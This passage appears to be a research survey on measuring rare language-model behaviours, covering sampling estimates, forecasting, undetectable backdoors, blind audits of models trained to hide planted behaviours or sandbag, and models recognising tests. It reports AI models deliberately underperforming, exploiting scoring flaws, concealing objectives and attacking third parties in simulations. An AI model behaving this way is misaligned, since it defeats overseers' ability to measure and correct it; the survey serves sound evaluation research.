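Each threshold contributes a factor of 0.1. If k thresholds come before the target and a share s of the last set reaches it, the estimated probability is 0.1ᵏ × s.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, and the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the last set reached the target, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 calls, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one such reply. For GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%.

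Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases. Each time, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They haven't validated RareTrap for much rarer events.

A bigger limitation is that the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and the result depends on which second model supplies the embedding space. The estimated rate of extreme repetition for Qwen3.8-27B was 5.0% with one second model and 0.09% with another. The method can therefore compare models on the same prompts, but it can't estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

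The search also needs a score that rises gradually as it gets closer to the behaviour. Excessive length can be scored this way, because a reply can be somewhat too long, but a model that misbehaves only after one exact phrase may show no partial signs for the search to follow.

### Forecasting from a small test

A developer may have to predict the worst case among far more prompts than it can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a reply to it shows the behaviour. Some prompts have higher probabilities than others even when no reply in a test shows the behaviour.

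Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values, suggests that for large n:

ln(−ln Q(n)) = c − d ln n

Jones and colleagues fit c and d to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend the line. As an invented example, suppose Q is 1 in a million for n = 100 and 1 in 100,000 for n = 1,000. The formula then gives about 1 in 15,000 for n = 10,000 and 1 in 3,000 for n = 100,000.

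One test of this method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the errors must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts in the sample.

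Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from log-probabilities. In a smaller experiment that used repeated sampling, the forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether any prompt's probability would exceed one half.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the two distributions differ, as they will if people adapt their requests to get around refusals. They also didn't test forecasts for deployments more than 1,000 times the size of the test.

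### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a secret condition, called the trigger. If no sampled prompt meets this condition, the model may look normal in every reply, however large the sample.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors in classifiers are impossible to find in practice. A dishonest trainer can use a secret key to alter any input slightly so that the classifier gives the output the trainer wants.

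The theorem for black-box access covers any classifier. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which anyone can check but nobody can forge without the key. The trainer can then make a backdoored copy of the classifier, and no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem can find an input on which the copy and the original differ. So an auditor could choose every query carefully, compare the answers with those of a clean original, and still find no difference.

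Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a theorem for auditors who can see the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, a fixed set of randomly chosen waves, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. No efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model of either kind from one without a backdoor, provided that certain problems have no efficient solution. For the Fourier features these are problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and for the network they involve finding a small hidden pattern in random data.

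These theorems don't imply that ordinary models contain backdoors or acquire them by accident, because the trainer has to tamper with the classifier or with the random numbers used in training. The theorems also don't show that someone could hide a backdoor in a large language model from an auditor who has its weights, because such models have many trained layers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to the inputs can disable a backdoor, even one the user hasn't found, if the user knows how much the trainer can alter an input.

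Many backdoor attacks work only through poisoned training examples, which teach the model to respond to the trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that the trigger rule in such attacks can't be cryptographically hard to reconstruct. The model can learn only a rule that an efficient method can learn from examples, so an auditor with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

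This is reassuring for an auditor who has the weights and many inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, but it is of little use to someone with a few ordinary outputs, because the theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

### What auditors have found in practice

Blind exercises, in which auditors don't know what the organisers have planted, show how well real audits work. Results so far are mixed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how it was scored.

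In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave the auditors a harder task and widened their access in two phases. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were honest but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagging all three honest models as underperforming. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They then classified two correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

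Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in both models that were underperforming on purpose. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. The exercise was too small to give general error rates, and the first team was trying to mislead the auditors. Still, the exercise shows that a suspicious transcript is weak evidence of deliberate underperformance, because honest models can also behave oddly.

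*AuditBench* is much larger, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each model and trained the models not to confess. The behaviours included flattery, inventing citations and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model by questioning it and then making ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

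| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus an alteration of internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

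The three most successful tools used varied inputs generated by a second model. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, these tools were no better than ordinary chat, so variety seems to matter a lot. Tools that read or altered the tested model's internal activity did worse.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in language models and had an agent try to identify them. Through ordinary chat, the agent reliably found behaviours that show in many replies, such as flattery. It rarely discovered that a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. When the agent could have the model write many messages as the user, some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to plant it.

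The success rate also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly found that the more readily a model put its planted bias into words, the more often a black-box audit found it, with a correlation of 0.79. These success rates therefore may not apply to a model that acquired its behaviour in another way.

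Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, and the agent had ten guesses at what it was. The success rates therefore don't measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none.

### Training a model to report its own behaviour

Models' ordinary self-descriptions predict their behaviour poorly, but an auditor with the weights and the fine-tuning data can train a model to describe itself more accurately. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, do this by adding a small set of weights, which they call SAR. While the model answers questions about itself, these weights push its internal activity towards what its fine-tuning data produces.

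They tested SAR on seven models with planted behaviours and one without. One of the seven, trained on fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, gave harmful advice when a prompt mentioned the sea. With SAR, at least one of five answers described the right behaviour for 66% of 100 questions, averaged across the eight models. The average was 39% for an earlier method that trains one set of added weights on many models with known behaviours. With SAR, 29% of all answers described behaviours the model didn't have, compared with 59% with the earlier method.

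The model without a planted behaviour was trained on ordinary answers written by people. For this model, a hit meant reporting that its answers were unusually thorough, a harmless tendency that the training had reinforced. The hit rate was 72% with SAR, 36% with the earlier method and 55% with neither. Most of the earlier method's wrong answers about this model described invented quirks.

The experiment included only one harmless model, so it can't establish how often SAR would wrongly flag one. The 29% is an average over all eight models, most of which did have something to report.

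There is good evidence that SAR detects what the model has learned and doesn't merely summarise its training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński applied it at several stages of training to a model that was learning to switch to French after a trigger. The training data were the same throughout, but SAR's hit rate was at most 8% before the model had reliably learned the behaviour and above 50% afterwards.

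An auditor should treat such a report as a hypothesis and test it with prompts on the subject it names.

### When the model recognises a test

The rule of three applies to real use only if the model answers test prompts as it would answer the same prompts from real users. A model that recognises a test may act differently. If it does, the sample represents its behaviour in tests, and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of that behaviour.

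Many tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. These figures come from asking the model afterwards, so they don't show that it noticed the test while answering or changed its behaviour. The model's reasoning included mentions of being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in tests of misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

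Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model recognises 99% of an evaluation's prompts as tests and always behaves well on those prompts. Then only 300 of 30,000 clean answers are evidence about real use, and the upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour in real use rises from 0.01% to 1%. If the model recognises every prompt, the sample gives no upper bound.

For the UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and measured how often they tried to attack an uninvolved third party. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. However, the possibility of an alignment test came up much more often in the newer Anthropic models' reasoning than in Mythos 5's, where it appeared in only 2% of runs. The researchers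 therefore couldn't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment rather than to the models recognising the test.

A model is less likely to recognise a test when the prompts come from real conversations, because they contain few signs of one. In Williams and colleagues' simulated deployments, all three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.
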